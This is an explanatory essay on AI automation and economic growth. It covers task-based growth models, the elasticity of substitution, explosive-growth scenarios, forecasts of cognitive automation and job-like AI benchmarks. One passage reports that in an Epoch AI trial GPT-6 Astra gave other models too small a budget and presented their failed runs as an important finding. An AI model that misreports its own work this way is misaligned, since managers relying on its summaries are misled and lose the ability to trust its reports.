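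The share a can also stand for a share of spending, which is easier to measure than a count of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the version in which workers do not move to other tasks. They note that software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. They assume that cognitive labor accounts for half of all wages and a third of GDP. If it became unlimited and free, GDP would rise by about 19 percent with σ at 0.3, their preferred value.

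The 19 percent figure depends heavily on what the cognitive workers do next. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labor in those tasks would double and GDP would rise by about 48 percent. Accountants can't quickly become electricians, so 19 percent is reasonable for the first few years. Over several decades it is probably too low, because new workers would choose different careers.

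### From complements to substitutes

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) uses a similar model to show why completing automation can reverse its effect on workers. In the model, making a product requires two complementary tasks, and people and machines are substitutes within any task that machines can do. Machines can do only one of the tasks under partial automation and both under full automation.

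In a simple numerical version, σ is 0.5 and each of 100 workers can do one unit of either task. Machines are equally good at every task they can do. The wage is the output one more worker would add.

| Units of work machines can do | Output, partial | Wage, partial | Labor share, partial | Output, full | Wage, full | Labor share, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
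| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 300 | 150 | 1.13 | 75% | 200 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1.65 | 91% | 550 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1.96 | 99% | 5,050 | 0.50 | 1% |

Up to 100 units, it makes no difference whether machines can do the second task, because they do the first and the workers they replace move to the second. Beyond that, under partial automation, everyone works on the second task, which machines can't do. Adding machines makes that work scarcer relative to the first task, so the wage and the labor share rise. Output approaches a ceiling of 200 because 100 people can't do more than 100 units of the second task.

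Under full automation, extra machines can do whichever task is scarce. They add to output exactly as extra workers would, so people and machines are perfect substitutes. Output grows without limit, while the wage stays at 0.50 and the labor share falls toward zero. If machines are relatively better at one of the tasks, Growiec finds a period when people and machines specialize and wages rise, before there are enough machines to do both tasks.

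If substitution within each task is imperfect, wages also rise under full automation, but more slowly than output. People may still work less. In Growiec's model, when households can choose their hours and live partly on income from machines, they work less under full automation and more under partial automation. This result assumes a representative household that owns the machines. Someone who owned none would have to keep working at whatever wage was offered.

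His examples are weaker than the model. He contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of fifteen founded. He also contrasts Borders bookstores with Amazon, which he says puts a book in a customer's hands without human input, but this overlooks Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers. These companies show that a new type of business can provide the same service with far less labor, but none comes close to full automation in the model's sense.

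### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti find that automation has contributed anywhere from none to most of US growth, depending on how it is defined. In their model, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, firms automate a task when capital becomes the cheaper way to do it. A task therefore counts as automated when firms actually use capital to do it, rather than when this becomes technically possible, though in a competitive economy without delays firms use a machine as soon as it is profitable.

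If automation means only the moment of switching from a worker to a machine, it contributes nothing to growth. Suppose a law firm switches when both cost $100 per contract, so it saves nothing that day. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, then after ten years the machine will cost about $70 for every $100 the worker would cost. The $30 saving comes from better machines, but the firm gets it only because it automated the task.

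Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. Spending on the automated tasks would have shrunk toward zero as those tasks got cheaper, so further improvements to the machines would have added little to growth.

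These figures depend on how many tasks firms automated. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool listed essential tasks in each sector and estimated how automated each one was at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks switching to machines each year.

As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they get more done in each. If σ is 0.3, this effect alone would raise labor productivity by 1.43 × 1.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Measured labor productivity, adjusted for the labor share, grew by 2.3 percent. The difference, about −0.1 percent a year, is the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of TFP growth. Better machines must account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP.

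The calculation is ingenious but depends heavily on its assumptions. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The share of TFP growth that would have been lost without further automation rises from 57 percent at an elasticity of σ = 0.1 to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, where TFP would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary, and in the January version they called the use of ChatGPT the paper's weak link.

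The share of tasks counted as automated also depends on which tasks are on the list. Jones and Tonetti include only tasks that existed throughout the period, such as tilling soil, and treat new technology as a new way of doing old tasks. They leave out newer tasks, such as repairing computers. Suppose machines do 81 of 100 original tasks, and people do all of the 50 tasks added since. Counting the new tasks lowers the automated share from 81 percent to 54 percent.

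Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed because, in a model with weak links, adding an essential task can reduce output. That is a good technical reason, but the assumption affects forecasts. If people keep inventing tasks that only people can do, automation might never be complete, no matter how soon machines can do all the old ones. Growiec points out, though, that new tasks don't protect workers if machines can do them from the start.

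### Two simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of which funds research, and the research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They run the model from 2020 with two sets of numbers. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as in the computer industry.

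With the historical numbers, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. With the computer industry's numbers, growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Infinite income means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it, and isn't a literal prediction.

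The second simulation is more a thought experiment than a forecast, since its growth rate in 2020 was already twice the historical average. It still shows how much weak links limit growth. Even if every machine in the economy improved as fast as computers have, it would take 40 years to overcome them.

For each set of numbers, Jones and Tonetti also consider three ways automation could end: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. With the historical numbers, the three growth paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if automation becomes complete. Otherwise it falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their own tasks. So a forecaster who accepts the historical numbers could predict growth in 2060 without a view on whether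 full automation is possible.

When the human share shrinks toward zero, the outcome depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number, Φ (phi). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Φ is 2.06 with the computer numbers and 0.95 with the historical numbers. In the historical case, with 1 percent population growth, the economy eventually grows by 19 percent a year, although it takes far longer than a century to reach that rate.

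When Φ is this close to 1, small changes in it greatly change the predicted long-run growth rate. Growth would settle at 9 percent if Φ were 0.9 and at 99 percent if it were 0.99. But this matters little for this century, because the economy takes so long to approach its final growth rate.

Jones and Tonetti have changed these numbers as they revised the paper. They put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent in the January 2026 version and 13 percent in the March version. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show a slow scenario much like the one from March and a faster version of the computer scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere." Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post about the paper, reports that growth in this scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040 and that σ is now 0.2. The revisions so far have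 not changed the main conclusion that growth accelerates slowly.

History supports the slow scenario to some extent. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even though electricity, engines and computers transformed the economy. In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what the computer should calculate. None of those earlier technologies could also take over the decisions, so the record is much better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

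### Models in which growth explodes

A 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones already included the possibility of explosive growth. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, bottlenecks may limit automation's effect on growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti's newer model mainly adds estimates of how quickly machines improve and firms automate.

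Once machines do everything, output depends only on the number of machines and how productive they are. Growth then equals the share of output that people invest, times the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and that it takes about $2.50 worth of machines to produce a dollar of yearly output, so a dollar's worth produces about 40 cents a year. A fully automated economy would then grow by only 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year.

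Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. The last row of the first table has no ceiling because it also assumes free, unlimited machines. For the economy to grow 30 percent a year while investing the same share of output, a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year. If machines became 10 percent more productive each year, they would reach that level in about 15 years, and growth would keep accelerating. Investing half of output would raise growth to 15 percent even without better machines.

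In their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the case for expecting explosive growth. The supply of human workers grows slowly, however much the economy produces. If AI can substitute for them, a richer economy can pay for more AI workers, who make it even richer, and new ideas make all of them more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider counterarguments such as regulation and physical bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

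Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to explore such scenarios. It links investment in computing power and better algorithms to automation, and automation to the wider economy. Users can change the assumptions and policies online, which helps show which assumptions matter. Any explosive growth in the model is only as credible as the inputs behind it.

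All of these arguments allow explosive growth to begin before full automation. The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which larger training runs allow AI to do more tasks. The post adds a permanent limit on the share of tasks that AI can do.

| Most tasks AI can ever do | How long growth stays at 10% a year or more | Peak growth of world output |
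|---|---|---|
| 100% | Indefinitely | 85% a year |
| 99% | 63 years | 81% a year |
| 90% | 34 years | 60% a year |
| 80% | 14 years | 44% a year |
| 60% | 10 years | 23% a year |
| 40% | 5 years | 12% a year |
| 20% | Never reaches 10% | 6% a year |

When the limit on the share of tasks AI can do is 60 percent or higher, the surge begins by 2038. It ends because weak links eventually constrain growth, but with a 90 percent limit it lasts more than three decades. The post calls double-digit growth explosive, and AI that can do 40 percent of tasks is enough to produce it. Reaching the 30 percent growth threshold would require a limit somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. None of the partly automated economies grows explosively in the sense used in Jones and Tonetti's paper, which is infinite income in finite time.

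The post also examines what happens if some tasks are much harder to automate than others. If half of all tasks need up to a billion times more computing power than the rest, 41 years pass between the start of double-digit growth and full automation. Growth still peaks at 37 percent.

The post's dates deserve little weight because its model lets firms use AI as soon as it can do a task and ties AI's ability to the size of a single training run. The more general lesson, that growth can surge without full automation, is convincing, since the first table also implies enormous gains from partial automation. How fast those gains arrive depends on how quickly firms automate, which is the main difference from Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also shows such a surge, with 15 percent growth while AI does less than a third of the economy's work.

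### Wages after full automation

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth then depends on the amount of computing power, and the labor share falls toward zero.

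In Restrepo's model, wages end up at the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. If AI can do an hour's worth of legal research for $15, a firm won't pay an equally able person more than $15 an hour. Wages could be higher or lower than they are today, but they no longer rise just because the rest of the economy gets richer, as wages in bottleneck jobs do under partial automation.

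Having a job therefore doesn't protect someone's share of income. Everyone in Restrepo's economy could still be employed at decent wages while almost all income went to the owners of computing power. Someone who defines full automation as the absence of human workers would say this economy wasn't fully automated.

### How much the elasticity matters

Small changes in σ have large effects on these predictions. The table shows how output changes if 90 percent of equally important tasks become free.

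| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

This sensitivity can make summaries hard to compare. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports from Jones's essay that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which the summary describes as half of the economy's inputs. The formula in the March paper gives the same 19 percent with cognitive labor at a third of GDP. Both can be right, because a share of one half with σ at 0.2 gives almost exactly the same result as a share of one third with σ at 0.3.

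Jones and Tonetti defend a low elasticity of substitution between tasks with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms can also respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently. If an input's share of income falls as it becomes more abundant, it is evidently a poor substitute for other inputs.

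This is good evidence that σ is below one, but weaker evidence that it is 0.2 or 0.3, because the estimates come from fairly modest price changes. If human tutoring cost a hundred times as much as an AI tutor, parents might stop using human tutors in a way that past data don't show.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that match typical workers by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, with energy as a likely remaining limit. The argument works for wages, since people gain nothing from a bottleneck they can't help relieve. It works less well for growth, because if energy or land is essential and hard to expand, the elasticity still determines how much its scarcity holds back output.

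### Research aimed at the weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, and researchers cannot target the tasks that hold back the economy. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers this unrealistic because the incentive to fix bottlenecks would be intense. The production function supports his view. If machines do 90 percent of tasks almost for free, nearly all spending goes to the remaining 10 percent, and anyone who could automate one of those tasks would make a fortune.

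Jones and Tonetti's data offer a partial answer. Firms have always had reasons to automate expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects their efforts. To justify predicting a much faster rate, Coey would need to show that AI makes research easier to direct or that the rewards will grow much larger.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe how automation could become nearly complete without anyone planning it. Doing a task generates data that helps machines learn it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy has to keep doing plenty of the scarce ones, which produces the data needed to automate them. If returns to data don't diminish too quickly, machines eventually do almost every task.

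Farboodi and colleagues find that wages then rise at first but stagnate in the long run. This reverses the usual effect of weak links, which make human work more valuable as long as machines' abilities are fixed. In this model, work in the bottleneck jobs helps train the machines that replace it. Growth explodes once the economy can also accumulate capital, but without capital accumulation the last stages of automation are slow. People keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Farboodi and colleagues would therefore count those tasks as not automated, while a survey about feasibility would count them as automated.

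Coey also notes that the model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. He doubts, too, that the parameters for research will stay the same. In the model, if research effort grows 1 percent faster, ideas eventually grow only a third of a percent faster. If AI raised that third to a half, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.43, and growth in the historical scenario would eventually explode. However, this would take about 120 years by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, so the change could make little difference to a forecast for 2050.

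He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti could reply that digital workers are a kind of capital, and that their model already lets capital do any task it can do cheaply enough. The real disagreement is about how soon capital will be able to do the hardest tasks cheaply enough. If AI agents improve at those tasks much faster than past machines did, the historical numbers are wrong for them, whether the model treats them as workers or as capital.

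His last suggestion affects the long run. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so computers never make people better at the tasks they still do. A nurse who uses AI to monitor patients is a counterexample. If such tools raised productivity in the remaining human tasks by 3 percent a year instead of 0.5, growth under permanently partial automation would also settle at about 3 percent. Augmentation could then keep the economy growing at a normal pace indefinitely.

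Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. His criticisms are good reasons to distrust the slow scenario as a central forecast, but they don't show how much faster growth would be.

### Tasks that people want people to do

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sports. Rewiring is hard for robots, but even if robots could play football brilliantly, most fans would presumably still want to watch people. The forum post on partial automation gives the similar example of fancy buildings that hire doormen even though automatic doors are common.

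Respondents to AI Impacts' survey were supposed to ignore work for which being human is an advantage, so such tasks don't prevent full automation under the survey's definitions. In a growth model based on what machines actually do, the same tasks count as unautomated. An economy could therefore reach full automation of labor in the survey's sense but remain partly automated forever in the model.

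Whether tasks left to humans slow growth depends on which kinds of production require them. Bayesian Investor points out that people may continue to do dementia care and sports, but that expanding Elon Musk's businesses doesn't require either. If machines can do everything required to build more machines, they can multiply regardless of how many people work in sports. The standard production function leaves out this possibility because it makes every task essential to a single kind of output.

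Measured GDP might still grow slowly, because statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. Suppose output of machine-made goods grows by 30 percent a year and output of human services by 0.5 percent. If people spend half of their money on each, GDP grows by about 15 percent. If machine-made goods become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by about 3.5 percent, even though output of those goods is still growing by 30 percent. A forecast of explosive growth in the number of machines and a forecast of modest GDP growth could therefore both be right.

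## Remote, cognitive and physical work

Machines could multiply without people only if they could do the physical work of building chips, robots and power plants. Many forecasts of full automation leave this work out. Some cover only work that people do at a computer, while others cover all cognitive work. The choice of definition can move the forecast date by years or decades, even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same.

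### How much work each domain covers

Remote work is work a person can do entirely through a computer from another place, such as writing software or keeping accounts. Cognitive work is broader and includes thinking and communicating in any job. A nurse who decides which patient to see first is doing cognitive work, although she couldn't do it from home. The broadest category, all labor, also includes moving and handling things.

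In the insurance office from earlier, AI could do all of the remote work, 75 percent of the cognitive work and 60 percent of the work as a whole. The eight cognitive tasks are the six remote ones, which AI can do, plus staffing the front desk and interviewing witnesses at the scene, which are mostly conversation but happen in person. Inspecting damage and checking repairs count as physical work because they may require somebody to climb onto a roof.

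The best estimate of how much work across the US economy can be done remotely dates from the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O*NET's descriptions of occupations to rule out jobs that involve, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. They found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. If wages are 60 percent of national income, these jobs' wages are about 28 percent of it. The estimate counts whole jobs, so it leaves out the paperwork that nurses and builders could do from anywhere.

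Cognitive work's share of wages is harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti assume it is half. This is probably too low for the broad definition, because remote jobs alone account for 46 percent of wages, and much of what managers, teachers and doctors do in person is cognitive too.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He points out that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. A headline that omitted the definition would make his claim about computer work read as a claim about employment.

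### Fifteen forecasts of cognitive automation

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how fifteen forecasters have revised their median dates since 2023. They include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting tools, also includes its own forecasts.

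Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though Besiroglu did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The fifteen judgments aren't independent, since the forecasters read one another and react to the same new models.

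Their supposedly shared milestone is the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. But the article's title refers to all cognitive labor, and its chart caption gives dates for when most of it "will be fully automated". These are at least three different events, and their dates could be far apart, because machines could become able to do most cognitive labor years before they can do all of it, and firms may take years more to use them.

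The forecasters' own milestones also differ. Amodei's "country of geniuses", with its millions of very fast systems, is more demanding than the shared definition. The Metaculus question that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed includes physical tasks. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population has to run power plants and chip factories. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people on its chart, but it included those whose definitions seemed close enough to be informative.

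The tracker is therefore better evidence of changes in a forecaster's views than of disagreements between forecasters. If one forecaster gives 2030 for most cognitive labor and another gives 2036 for all of it, they may agree. But a forecaster who keeps the same definition and moves from 2036 to 2032 has changed their mind.

### Four tests of remote work

Forecasters can check their expectations for remote work against tests of AI on job-like tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses individual tasks from 44 US occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's work on the same task. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

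The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI on whole freelance projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Epoch AI, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the one the client paid for, and the AI passes if its version is at least as good.

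The best score was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, compared with about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

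Better models explain only part of the rise to 15.8 percent. The newer agents could work for up to 24 hours in professional software, and a second AI reviewed their drafts and sent them back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. Missing data had a smaller effect on the result. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Fable 5 had passed 16.1 percent of those, and would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22.

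In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested far more kinds of work, but only the parts that AI could do in writing. They kept the O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits.

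Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7. About 50 percent scored at least 8, the level of an average worker, and 27 percent scored 9, better than average. The best models of mid-2024 passed about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and those of late 2025 passed more than 70 percent. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If 30 percent of attempts failed in late 2025 and the rate halves every two and a half years, about 9 percent will fail in early 2030, which agrees with their projection of 88 to 97 percent success, depending on the length of the task.

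Epoch AI ran the smallest of the four tests, on work its own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October 2026 that six models had tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, and considered a task ready for automation only if AI met them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a second trial in November, the best average rose to 82 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that trial met the standard for employees either.

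| Test | What AI has to produce | Pass standard | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One piece of work | Experts rate it against a professional's | Level with professionals (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | At least as good as the work the client paid for | 41.3% of projects (Fable 5.2) |
| MIT FutureTech | A written answer | A manager could use it without edits | Over 70% of 1.5-hour tasks (best models of late 2025) |
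| Epoch AI | A task from its own staff's work | Every requirement for an employee | No task passed; 82% of requirements (Fable 5.2) |

### Why the results differ so much

In late 2025, the best models passed about 70 percent of the 1.5-hour tasks in the MIT test but at most 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The projects' greater length explains little of this difference. Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, so going from 1.5 hours to 11.5 should lower it by about 6. Requiring the quality of an average worker, which is closer to the index's standard, lowers it by another 10 or so. The remaining gap of about 50 points must come mostly from the type of work and how evaluators judged it.

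A freelancer on the index has to open a client's files, use several professional programs and deliver a video or a 3D model, while AI in the MIT test only reads and writes text. Among groups of occupations, AI's success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 percent, and lowest in legal work, at 50 percent. The test covers only the written part of an electrician's job, so these rates don't mean that AI is closer to replacing electricians than lawyers.

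The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Mertens and colleagues kept tasks that a language model seemed likely to help with, which should raise the success rate they measured. Epoch AI instead dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the finding that AI passes none of the remaining tasks will partly be a result of this selection, however much of its work Epoch AI has automated.

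Whether partial credit is given matters even more. Suppose a client has ten requirements and rejects the work if it misses any of them. The table assumes that AI is equally likely to meet each requirement, and that missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.5 of 10 | 1% |
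| 82% | 8.2 of 10 | 14% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

On these assumptions, the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 percent corresponds to a rise from 69 to 92 percent in the chance of meeting each requirement. The score increases sixteenfold if the test grades whole projects, but only by a third if it gives partial credit. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same projects, which makes the difference smaller, but any test that grades whole projects will show a similar effect.

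The Center for AI Safety did not find that AI failed longer projects more often, as we would expect if longer projects simply had more requirements. AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can do, may therefore work well for software but poorly for remote work in general.

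The grader can change a score as much as the standard can. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 more than twice the human evaluators' rate. One reason is that AI is still poor at operating the software needed to inspect the work. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the design in it was crude. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

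### High scores and small effects

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Payrolls shrank by 6,000, which Berger considers ordinary monthly noise. So little job loss is surprising if GDPval measures how much office work AI can do, since AI had matched professionals on that benchmark months earlier. It is much less surprising given the Remote Labor Index, where no model had passed more than one project in 24 as of that spring.

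One explanation is that somebody has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour. AI attempts it first, the worker spends 15 minutes checking the result, and if it isn't good enough, the worker does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of 16 percent, the average task takes 65 minutes, which is longer than without AI. It takes 50 minutes at 41 percent and 21 minutes at 90 percent. Once AI is so reliable that nobody checks, the remaining 21 minutes disappear. Most of the reduction in human work therefore comes late, even if scores rise steadily.

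Mistakes can also be hard to notice. In Epoch AI's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a budget to finish. As a result, 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra presented as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the summary might have believed it.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of using AI. Each attempt by Fable 5 at a project in the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $150. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, this comes to as much as $950 per acceptable project, while the average project was worth about $600. If Fable 5.2 costs the same per attempt, its higher success rate lowers the figure to about $360. These rough estimates, which exclude the cost of checking the work, suggest that AI may have become cheaper than freelancers for the average project only in the second half of 2026.

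All of these tests also give AI work that somebody has already defined, whereas a freelancer also has to find clients and work out what they want. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a similar benchmark. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but conclude that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

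When AI takes over one part of a job, people often turn to another part. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI three tasks from his job, and it failed all of them. He gave even odds that it could rebuild a complicated interactive web page by late 2027, publish a finished article on two websites by mid-2028 and write an article he liked by early 2029. He expected several more years to pass after that before AI could do his whole job. If AI wrote better questions for podcast guests than he and his colleagues do, for example, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

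Freelance work seems to be changing more than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. The finding is also what one would expect while AI fails most projects, and it gives little evidence of what clients will do when AI can complete most of them.

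The scores may predict future effects better than they have so far. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months, and Hinchcliffe warns against extending this trend. It can't last, because two more doublings would put the score above 100 percent. But even if the score rose much more slowly, checking AI's work would soon take less time than doing the work.

### When machines could do physical work

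None of the four tests covers physical labor. Many people expect physical labor to take longer to automate because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while mathematics and logic are comparatively easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this idea to Restrepo's model, which assumes that computing power can eventually do all valuable work.

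In Bara's numerical example, the economy has one cognitive task and one physical task. Output is the square root of the product of the amounts of cognitive and physical work. Computers can do either task, but the physical one takes ten million times as much computing power. The economy starts with 10²² computing operations a year, growing by about 22 percent annually.

| | Cognitive work | Physical work |
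|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to replace an hour of human work | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Operations a year needed to match a billion hours of human work | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Years until the economy has that many | 11.5 | 92 |

In Bara's summary of the results, people earn all income at the start. After 11.5 years, computers do all the cognitive work, every worker does physical work, and people's share of income is 50 percent. It stays there for about eighty years, then falls to zero by year 100. That final drop is too fast, because machines take over physical work gradually in the model. Under its equations, people would still earn about 17 percent of income in year 100, and their share wouldn't fall to 1 percent until about year 115.

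During the eighty years in between, output grows by about 10 percent a year, and wages grow at the same rate because workers keep half of output. But this result depends on the production function, which sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at one. With an elasticity below one, as in the weak-link models, the labor share would rise back toward 100 percent and output would approach a ceiling. In Bara's version, labor would keep its half of income forever if some essential physical task could never be automated.

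The dates themselves deserve little weight. A billion hours is a year's work for about 500,000 people, but Bara compares it with the whole world's computing power. He also gives that computing power as 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but then uses the same number for operations per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example may start with far too little computing power. The larger figure would imply that computers could already have done all the cognitive work in 2025, which is clearly false.

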